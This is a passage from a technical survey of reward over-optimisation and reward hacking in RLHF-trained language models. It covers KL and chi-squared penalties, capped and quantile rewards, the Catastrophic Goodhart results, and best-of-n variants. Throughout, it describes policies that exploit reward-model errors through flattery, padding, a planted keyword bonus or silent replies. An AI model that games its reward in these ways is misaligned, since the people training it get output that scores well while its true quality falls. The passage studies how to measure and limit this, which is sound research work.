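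The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using PPO with several versions of the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
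| Cut off one standard deviation above and below a running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Bradley–Terry probability (PAR) | 70.8% |

The failure in the second row suggests that a moving ceiling does little. As the policy's scores improve, their running average rises too, so there is always more reward to gain. The logarithm in the third row has a fixed ceiling and a shape similar to Kolb's smooth cap, but it has no lower limit, so very poor answers still receive extreme rewards. Training with the logarithm avoided the collapse but did not improve on the starting model.

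Extreme rewards matter because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward. When rewards vary widely, the critic's predictions become unreliable and the policy changes erratically. PAR may therefore work partly by stabilising training. Fu and colleagues found that PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has no critic. In some of their runs with larger models and unchanged rewards, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with quality, which suggests a breakdown in training as well as over-optimisation.

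They also observed ordinary over-optimisation, and a hard ceiling on the reward reduced it. Strengthening the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. PAR mainly kept quality high for longer, which gave the researchers more time to stop training, but it did little to raise the quality of the best policy in each run. To check the automatic judgements, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from another dataset. They preferred the PAR-trained policy's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the judge for that dataset.

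With a weak KL penalty, the preference for higher scores levels off only when scores are already high. Fu and colleagues' main experiments used a penalty of 0.005, so the tilted distribution multiplies each text's probability by the exponential of 200 times its PAR reward. This multiplier is about 600 million times larger for a text that scores 4 points above the reference answer than for one that scores 2 points above it, but only about 3 times larger at 7 points than at 5. The effect is closer to a ceiling 5 points above the reference answer than to a preference for merely good texts.

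Best-of-n would not benefit from PAR. For any given reference answer, a higher score always gives a higher PAR reward, so the candidates stay in the same order and best-of-n picks the same one. A hard cap can change the outcome because candidates that reach the cap are tied, and the developer can choose among them at random.

A ceiling can also apply to only part of the reward. *IR³* (2026) separates an estimated reward into a sound part and a part linked to reward hacking. One of its methods limits the average of the hacking part, using a penalty that increases when the average exceeds the limit and decreases otherwise. Training can still push for high scores on the sound part, but the method depends on separating the two parts correctly.

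### Penalising suspiciously large gains

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* limits how a policy reaches a high score instead of limiting the score. It assumes that good writing rarely depends on a few particular tokens, so a single token that raises the reward sharply is probably exploiting an error. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much more reward the policy's most likely token would bring than a randomly sampled one. If the gain is unusually large, training makes that token less likely, but a small gain still counts in its favour.

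The experiment used GPT-2 models and a reward with a deliberate flaw. A classifier scored how positive a text was, with a normal maximum of about 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" received a score of 1. Fifty models trained with the new algorithm and 50 with ordinary PPO. The word appeared in 26% of the texts from the new algorithm and 85% of those from PPO. When the classifier scored the texts without the bonus, the two groups did about equally well.

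The new algorithm thus reduced the exploitation without lowering or raising the score for positive writing. Its models also began to exploit the bonus towards the end of training, and each step took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as with PPO.

The reward flaw in this experiment suits the method unusually well because a single word triggers the whole bonus. Padding and flattery can raise the reward a little with each sentence, so no single token has to stand out. The algorithm could also mistakenly penalise real improvements that depend on one token, such as the final digit of a sum or the word "not" in medical advice.

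## Does a KL penalty already supply the restraint?

A KL penalty already keeps a policy below the highest score it could reach. If it did so reliably and at the right strength, developers would have little need for quantilizers or capped rewards. The gap between the policy's score and that maximum depends on the penalty strength β, and the tilted distribution gives the exact relation.

### Where the tilted distribution comes from

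For a policy π, the KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now define a new distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

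Suppose a reference policy gives one of three answers. A short correct answer has a probability of 90%, a proxy reward of 1 and a true quality of 1. A detailed correct answer has a probability of 9.9%, a proxy reward of 2 and a true quality of 2. A worthless answer that the reward model overrates has a probability of 0.1%, a proxy reward of 3 and a true quality of 0.

| β | Short | Detailed | Overrated | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
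|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 | 30.7% | 58.9% | 10.4% | 1.80 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 2.22 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 3.00 | 0.01 |

Quality is best at a β of about 0.35, where the policy averages 1.2 points below the maximum score. The penalty therefore supplies restraint, but the developer has to tune β, just as the user of a quantilizer has to tune q.

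The overrated answer is 99 times rarer than the detailed one under the reference policy, but its one-point lead outweighs that once β falls below about 0.22. In general, a text k times rarer than a competitor becomes the more likely of the two when its lead in score exceeds β × log k. Rarity is weak protection because the logarithm grows slowly. At β = 0.1, a text a million times rarer than its competitor needs a lead of only 1.4 points.

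### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then approximates that posterior.

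Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward model is perfect, and a model that always writes the same text is of little use. They add that methods which move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results, so they credit the success of RLHF more to the target distribution than to maximising reward.

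The Bayesian view also distinguishes choosing a bad target distribution from failing to approximate a good one in training. Rejection sampling and similar methods can target a distribution without training. The quantilizer also fits the Bayesian view. If the only evidence is that a text's score lies in the top fraction q, the posterior is the reference policy restricted to texts in that fraction.

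In Bayesian terms, β represents how much the developer trusts the reward model, and a single β applies to every text. An extra point of score therefore counts as equally strong evidence whether the text is an ordinary summary or nonsense unlike anything in the training data, and where the score is misleading, the posterior will be too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their argument takes the reward model as given and offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts their view but notes that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues found for the gold reward.

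### Is it any worse than best-of-n?

Under the tilted distribution, which is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, two answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, as they do under best-of-n. If most high-scoring long answers were informative before training, most still are afterwards. This eases the earlier worry that reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, might teach a policy to write at length without adding information. Which method loses more quality at a given average score then depends on how score and quality vary together, and there is no general reason to expect reinforcement learning to lose more.

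However, a real network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. For example, a model might mix three habits: writing things that are both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. Suppose that training can change the mixture but not the habits, and that the reward measures persuasiveness. If the purely persuasive habit scores highest, training without a penalty gives it all the weight and truthfulness disappears. A small penalty would hardly change this outcome. Picking the most persuasive of many answers from the original mixture, however, would still favour truthful ones.

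The argument also fails when a rare text has an enormous score. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain worthless text once in a billion answers, and the reward model gives it a million points, while ordinary answers score close to zero. A policy that writes this text once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, adds 100 points to its average reward. Its KL divergence is

10⁻⁴ × log(10⁻⁴/10⁻⁹) + 0.9999 × log(0.9999) ≈ 0.001 nats

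Quality barely changes, because 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before, but the policy earns a huge reward with almost no KL penalty. The tilted distribution produces the worthless text nearly every time unless β is very large. Limiting the text to one answer in 10,000 requires a β of about 87,000. With a penalty that strong, a ten-point difference in reward between two ordinary answers changes their odds by about 0.01%, so the reward model has almost no effect on which ordinary answers the policy gives. Best-of-100 returns the text at most once in ten million answers, however high its score.

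### What Kwa and colleagues proved

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this can happen. It models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds that average reward while staying below that divergence. The proof constructs such policies. Choose a high threshold t, and shift probability towards texts that score above t until they make up a share c/t of the output. This raises the average reward by about c or more. For c = 10, the cost depends on the tail:

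- If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, the policy moves 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0024 nats at t = 100,000. Higher thresholds make the same gain cheaper.
- If the chance is e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the cost approaches 10 nats as t rises, so extreme scores offer no bargain.

When the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can have an arbitrarily high reward but almost the same average quality as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

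They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. Under those conditions there is no hacking threshold, and a developer who deliberately samples below the maximum loses quality without any benefit.

The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which might still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about projects that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In those projects, a policy that already hacks can gain more reward by making its hacks more extreme, and it can offset the added KL divergence by reducing the quality of its other answers.

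A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, which is a reason to use the caps and sigmoid-shaped rewards described earlier. But it works poorly when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Capped rewards would give a trading system, for example, no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### A high threshold fails under the same tails

Picking at random from all texts above a high reward threshold, instead of maximising reward, can still fail to improve quality. Kwa and colleagues showed this mathematically for cases where the error is independent of quality, its tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense), and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter. In these cases, as the threshold rises, the average quality of the texts above it falls back to the reference policy's average. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality instead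 grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

A quantilizer picks at random above a threshold, and lowering q raises that threshold. Heavy-tailed errors therefore make a strict quantilizer fail too, though a mild one can still do well. In a simplified example, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model scores 999 texts in 1,000 exactly right but gives the remaining one, whatever its quality, a score above all the others.

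| Fraction sampled (q) | Share of selected texts with a false score | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

The improvement comes from lowering the threshold, since choosing at random does not help a developer who sets q to 0.001. Leaving out the top thousandth would also help, raising the average at q = 0.01 from 2.43 to 2.70, but only because all the false scores in this example lie there. With a real heavy tail, errors mix with good texts at every level and gradually outnumber them as scores rise.

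However, as long as the errors are independent of quality, over-strict selection can bring quality back down to the reference policy's level but not below it. If a policy ends up worse than the reference policy, as in the Reddit experiments, the errors must be related to quality.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for random strings. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were too.

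Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama's chance of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote this string in 1% of its answers would be 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain for a small KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling would need more than a million draws to reach the same 13 nats.

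These measurements cover the reward, not its error, though a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error. The search could also try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Scores over a finite set of texts cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but in practice it matters whether they behave as if they did over the range that optimisation can reach.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. The true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which should not have happened if the reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that error and quality are related in practice, though they allow that the errors of OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

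They give an example of how little the errors need to depend on quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on texts within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other texts exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A score above 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre text with a large positive error, because texts that good are about a million times rarer than errors that large. However high the threshold, the texts scoring above it average less than one standard deviation above the mean in quality. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, that average would rise without limit as the threshold rose.

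### A penalty that grows with the ratio itself

The KL penalty is lenient towards rare texts because it depends on the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which a text becomes more likely. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence uses the factor itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1, over texts y drawn from π

In the example of the million-point text, the policy that writes that text once in 10,000 answers makes it 100,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. Its KL divergence is 0.001, but its χ² divergence is about 10.

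Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the χ² divergence is the right quantity to penalise, because it limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The reward model's average error on a new policy's texts is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error on the reference policy's texts.

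If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a text about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was to begin with. Adding a χ² penalty of the same strength reduces this to roughly 1 + R/β. In the three-answer example, a penalty of β times half the χ² divergence, with β = 0.1, yields the detailed answer 98% of the time and the overrated one 2% of the time. Average quality is 1.96, compared with at most 1.49 under a KL penalty of any strength. Quality improves because the detailed answer starts out 99 times as common as the overrated one. If a brilliant answer were as rare as the overrated one and had the same reward, the χ² penalty would limit it just as much.

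Huang and colleagues built their penalty into DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in its loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), and called the result χPO. They proved that, with a suitable β, χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any policy whose typical texts the data cover well. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation data. The table gives the share of comparisons won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

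| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO performed about equally at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO's advantage appears when the developer trains for too long or sets β too low, partly because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, which kept the policy much closer to the reference policy. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

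Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty from a different starting point. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ over the reference policy's texts. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

The bound makes no assumption about tails or independence, and it also applies to quantilizers, whose χ² divergence is 1/q − 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, sampling from the top 30% guarantees a true gain of at least 0.30 standard deviations, but for the top 10% the lower limit is slightly negative. A developer who knows only the correlation can therefore be sure of an improvement only if selection is very mild.

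In an RLHF experiment that used a large reward model as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37 and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty, so nearly all of the benefit came from using a well-tuned penalty of either kind.

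Laidlaw and colleagues found a larger difference in tasks with many steps, where small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, training with a penalty on changes in individual actions did not improve on the starting policy, while training with a penalty on changes in the situations reached, such as a patient's glucose levels, improved on it considerably. The two penalties are the same when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, but they may differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

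### Replacing the score with a rank

Another way to limit the effect of an enormous score is to ignore its size. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a text's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. The million-point text then gets a reward of 1, barely more than the next best answer.

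Their main purpose was to make training simpler. The tilted distribution contains the number Z, which is usually impossible to estimate, because rare texts with high scores dominate it. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles, however, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model, which gives Z exactly:

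Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

Once Z is known, developers can calculate each text's target probability from its own reward and train the policy towards it by ordinary regression, without comparing pairs of answers.

Under this formula, the top-ranked text becomes exp(1/β)/Z times as likely as before, which is almost exactly 1/β for small β. A KL penalty on quantile rewards therefore has the quantilizer's guarantee, with β in place of q. At β = 0.01, no text becomes more than 100 times as likely, the average percentile is 0.990 and the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 gives almost the same figures. So with quantile rewards, the argument that a KL penalty is no worse than best-of-n holds even when some scores are enormous.

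If a reward model scores bad texts highest, ranking leaves them at the top. Matrenok and colleagues tested the method, QRPO, mainly as a way to train better models. On programming problems, it raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Chat models trained with QRPO were also less biased towards long answers than those trained with DPO. But another method that used the reward model's scores without turning them into ranks also reduced this bias, so ranking probably does not explain the reduction.

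### When the reference policy is only a prediction of people

All these penalties are based on the assumption that closeness to the reference policy is a sign of safety. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption is wrong when the reference policy is a model that predicts what trusted people would write.

In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor has to give some probability to things that people would never do, because its data do not rule them out. By Occam's razor, it gives more of this probability to simple behaviours than to complicated ones. Training for reward can lead a policy to find and adopt such a behaviour. The switch adds to the KL divergence, but continuing the behaviour adds very little, because the predictor soon gives the new pattern a high probability of continuing.

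Cohen and colleagues studied an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program. They proved that, after any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward. That policy's KL divergence from the predictor depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the goal and the event. With more training data, fewer easily described events remain unprecedented, but their number falls so slowly that the safe limit on KL divergence hardly rises.

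They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, the unmodified model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers tried an ordinary KL penalty but struggled to tune it, because the penalty became too small to matter once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that stopped the policy from learning. So they switched to a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

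With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few turns. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy. Longer conversations with the same budget had at least as large a share of empty turns despite a lower KL divergence per token, so a small divergence per token does not rule out this failure.

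A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The policy was close to the model but probably much further from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict. Quantilizers share this weakness, since they too measure rarity by the model's own probabilities. The experiment supports the theory's prediction that switching to simple behaviour adds little KL divergence. But it used a crude reward and did not test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple.

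Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It uses a set of plausible models of how the trusted people behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a system that stays close to this reference policy stays at least as close to the trusted people's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the policy for a language model.

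### How developers use the penalty now

The KL penalty is still standard when a learned reward model supplies the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient β to zero, arguing that it steadies ordinary RLHF but discourages a model from finding new ways to reason. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) links the penalty to learned reward models, which such tasks do not need. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. But *iGRPO* (2026), another method for training reasoning, keeps a penalty on every token.

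This pattern makes sense if the checker is nearly always right, since there is then little error to exploit. But checkers make mistakes, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty only partly protects against them. The penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, but not in which direction. It guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the reference policy seldom hacks and the trained policy stays close to it.

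Dropping the penalty can also destabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error grew as training went on. But the KL term measured distance from the policy that had written the latest batch of answers, not from a fixed reference policy, so it prevented erratic updates without tying the model to its starting point.

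Even when β is stated, the penalty may not have the expected effect. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples and then compute how to change the weights to reduce it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating the simplest estimate, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over sampled texts, produces a correction that averages zero, so the penalty appears in the code but does not restrain the policy. Another common estimate does restrain the policy, but training then converges to something other than the tilted distribution. In experiments with checkable answers, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that set-ups with unbiased corrections produced better models, both on tasks like those in training and on others.

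Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, this only weakens the penalty, because tilting a distribution k times with strength β gives the same result as tilting it once with strength β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches. The proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated replacement. The researchers attribute the difference to the path that training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not include.

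## Does choosing less greedily among n samples give better text?

A developer who trains with a KL penalty has to train another model to try a different penalty strength. Drawing n answers and choosing among them lets the developer change how strongly to favour high scores at any time, without retraining. Best-of-n favours them most strongly, since it always takes the highest-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n chooses partly at random from the same n answers.

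### The softened choice

Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, define the method in three steps:

1. Draw n answers from the reference policy and score each of them.
2. Give each answer a weight of exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is a positive number called the temperature.
3. Pick one answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

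The temperature has the same role as the penalty strength in KL-regularised training, so β can stand for both. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 2.8 and 3.

| Score | Chance at β = 1 | Chance at β = 0.1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 2.8 | 35.3% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 43.1% | 88.1% | 100% |

At β = 1, the average score is 2.65, compared with 2.2 for a purely random pick. The choice approaches that random pick as β grows and best-of-4 as β shrinks towards zero.

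An answer's chance of being returned depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. At β = 1, the top two answers are almost equally likely, which is sensible if the reward model can't reliably detect a difference of 0.2. But if the top answer scored 10 instead of 3, soft best-of-4 would return it 99.9% of the time. Soft best-of-n therefore returns a greatly overrated text almost as often as best-of-n does, whereas picking at random from the top two would return it only half the time. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem by converting scores to percentiles before applying the weights.

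### How many draws the tilted distribution needs

With β fixed and n growing, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution. The probability that it returns a text y is

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × the average of 1 / (mean weight of the n answers)

where y is one of the n answers and the others are fresh draws. The tilted distribution has the same form, except that it divides by Z, the mean weight over everything the reference policy might write. More draws bring the sample mean closer to Z.

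Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which mathematicians write as O(1/n), and they also proved that no faster rate holds in general. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

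sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

At β = 1, this guarantees a gap below 0.005 nats with 64 draws. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing even 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. A low temperature requires more draws because it puts most of the probability on rare, high-scoring texts, and the method can't return a text it hasn't drawn.

A similar bound applies to the average reward. If tilting makes a text with the maximum score 100 times as likely as it was before, soft best-of-n's average reward is at most 50% below the tilted distribution's with 99 draws, and at most 9% below it with 1,000.

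Soft best-of-n limits over-optimisation because extra draws can't push the policy past the tilted distribution. In the earlier example with a short, a detailed and an overrated answer, best-of-n reaches an average quality of 1.91 at about 38 draws, but this falls to 0.74 at 1,000 and then towards zero as the worthless overrated answer is chosen increasingly often. Soft best-of-n at β = 0.35 settles at 1.49 as the number of draws grows.

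In this example, choosing less greedily prevents the collapse but loses much of the quality, because it keeps returning short answers, which outnumber the detailed ones nine to one. A developer who knew roughly how many samples to draw would do better to draw that many and take the one with the highest reward.

### A random number of draws

Khalaf and colleagues propose another method, best-of-Poisson, that always takes the top answer but varies the number of candidates. It draws a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then draws k + 1 answers and returns the one with the highest score. Averaging the best-of-n weights over the possible values of k gives a text at position u in the ranking the weight

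(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1))

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution's weight is a pure exponential in u. Best-of-Poisson's weight differs mainly by the factor μu + 1, which varies slowly when u is near 1. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that, at the same average reward, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore imitate KL-regularised training at any strength by adjusting one number, without any training. This match applies to percentile rewards; the tilted distribution for raw scores can look completely different if one score is enormous.

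The advantage over ordinary best-of-n is also small. With 100 draws on average, best-of-Poisson has almost the same average percentile (0.990) and KL divergence (3.61 nats) as best-of-100, and the same limit on how much more likely it can make any text. Best-of-Poisson is more useful when selection is mild, because going from one draw to two is a large step and μ can take any value in between.

### One turning point, usually

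How does true quality change as the choice becomes stricter? Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem for methods in which a stronger setting shifts probability steadily towards higher-scoring texts, including best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. It states that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which leaves four patterns:

- The true reward rises throughout.
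- It rises and then falls, as in ordinary over-optimisation.
- It falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking".
- It falls from the start.

Gao and colleagues measured the second pattern, and the fourth appeared in some of the tests on short programs.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point if its score is in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and nothing otherwise. The average under best-of-n is 0.51 with one draw, 0.08 with five, 0.62 with 100 and almost zero with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion holds for both methods if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The earlier example of a reward model that overrates long answers meets this condition.

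### Tuning the choice with true scores

If quality has a single peak, a developer can find it by looking for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, does this in four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert each proxy score to a percentile.
3. Use these pairs to estimate how the average true reward changes with the method's setting, which is n, μ or the temperature.
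4. Find the setting at which the estimated change is zero.

For best-of-n, with Q(u) as the average true quality at position u, the condition is

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose quality is Q(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰, where u is the score's percentile expressed as a fraction. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 94th percentile and falls steeply to 0.5 at the top. The average quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 50), which is highest at n = 11.25. Best-of-11 averages 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a single draw and 0.66 for best-of-100.

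The condition for soft best-of-n is easier to interpret. At the best temperature, the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the texts the method returns. Lowering the temperature helps as long as the higher-scoring texts in that group still tend to be better.

HedgeTune needs some true scores, but only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every sample. The result can be no better than those scores. If the judge, like the reward model, scores flattery too highly, HedgeTune will recommend choosing too greedily.

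In their first experiment, described earlier, the proxy was wrong only among the top 5% of answers, and a tuned soft best-of-n gained about 10% over best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote all the answers to a single prompt from the Reddit summarisation data, and a second Pythia model scored them. The researchers built in the error by setting the true reward equal to the proxy except at the top, where it fell linearly as the proxy rose.

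Best-of-n returns an answer from the faulty top 5% in 92% of cases at 50 draws, but in only about half of cases at 14. The 10% gain comes from comparing a tuned temperature with an untuned number of draws, so it shows how much choosing less greedily helps a developer who has already drawn too many answers, not that it works better than drawing fewer.

The second experiment used trained reward models and data from Coste and colleagues, which included 12,600 answers by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM's preferences to train 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or a quarter of the labels corrupted. They repeated each run with four random seeds, then scored all the answers to 800 of the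 prompts.

Where over-optimisation appeared, best-of-n and best-of-Poisson each performed best at a certain number of draws and declined beyond it. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature reached the peak value and avoided that decline. In runs where the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, it was best to ignore the proxy and return a random answer. Tuning the temperature and tuning the number of draws therefore appear to give about the same quality.

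### When softening should help

In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by their regret, which is how far a method's expected true reward falls below that of the best possible policy. They expressed both rewards as percentiles between 0 and 1 and derived an upper limit on each method's regret.

The limit for best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any text. The limit for soft best-of-n depends instead on an average of the squared errors, which gives extra weight to large errors but approaches the ordinary mean squared error as the temperature rises. Soft best-of-n therefore depends less on a single very large error, but its limit has an extra term, β × log C, where 1/C is the chance that the reference policy writes a text with the highest true reward. If that chance is 1 in 100, the term is 0.46 at β = 0.1,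 nearly half of the whole range.

With a perfect reward model, the upper limit on regret is lower for best-of-n than for soft best-of-n, but rare, very large reward errors can reverse this. A lower limit doesn't prove a better result, and these limits are loose. They also multiply the reward model's error by a factor that grows as top-scoring texts become rarer. If texts with the highest true reward and texts with the highest proxy reward each appear once in 100 tries, an error above 0.05 puts the limit above 1, the largest regret possible.

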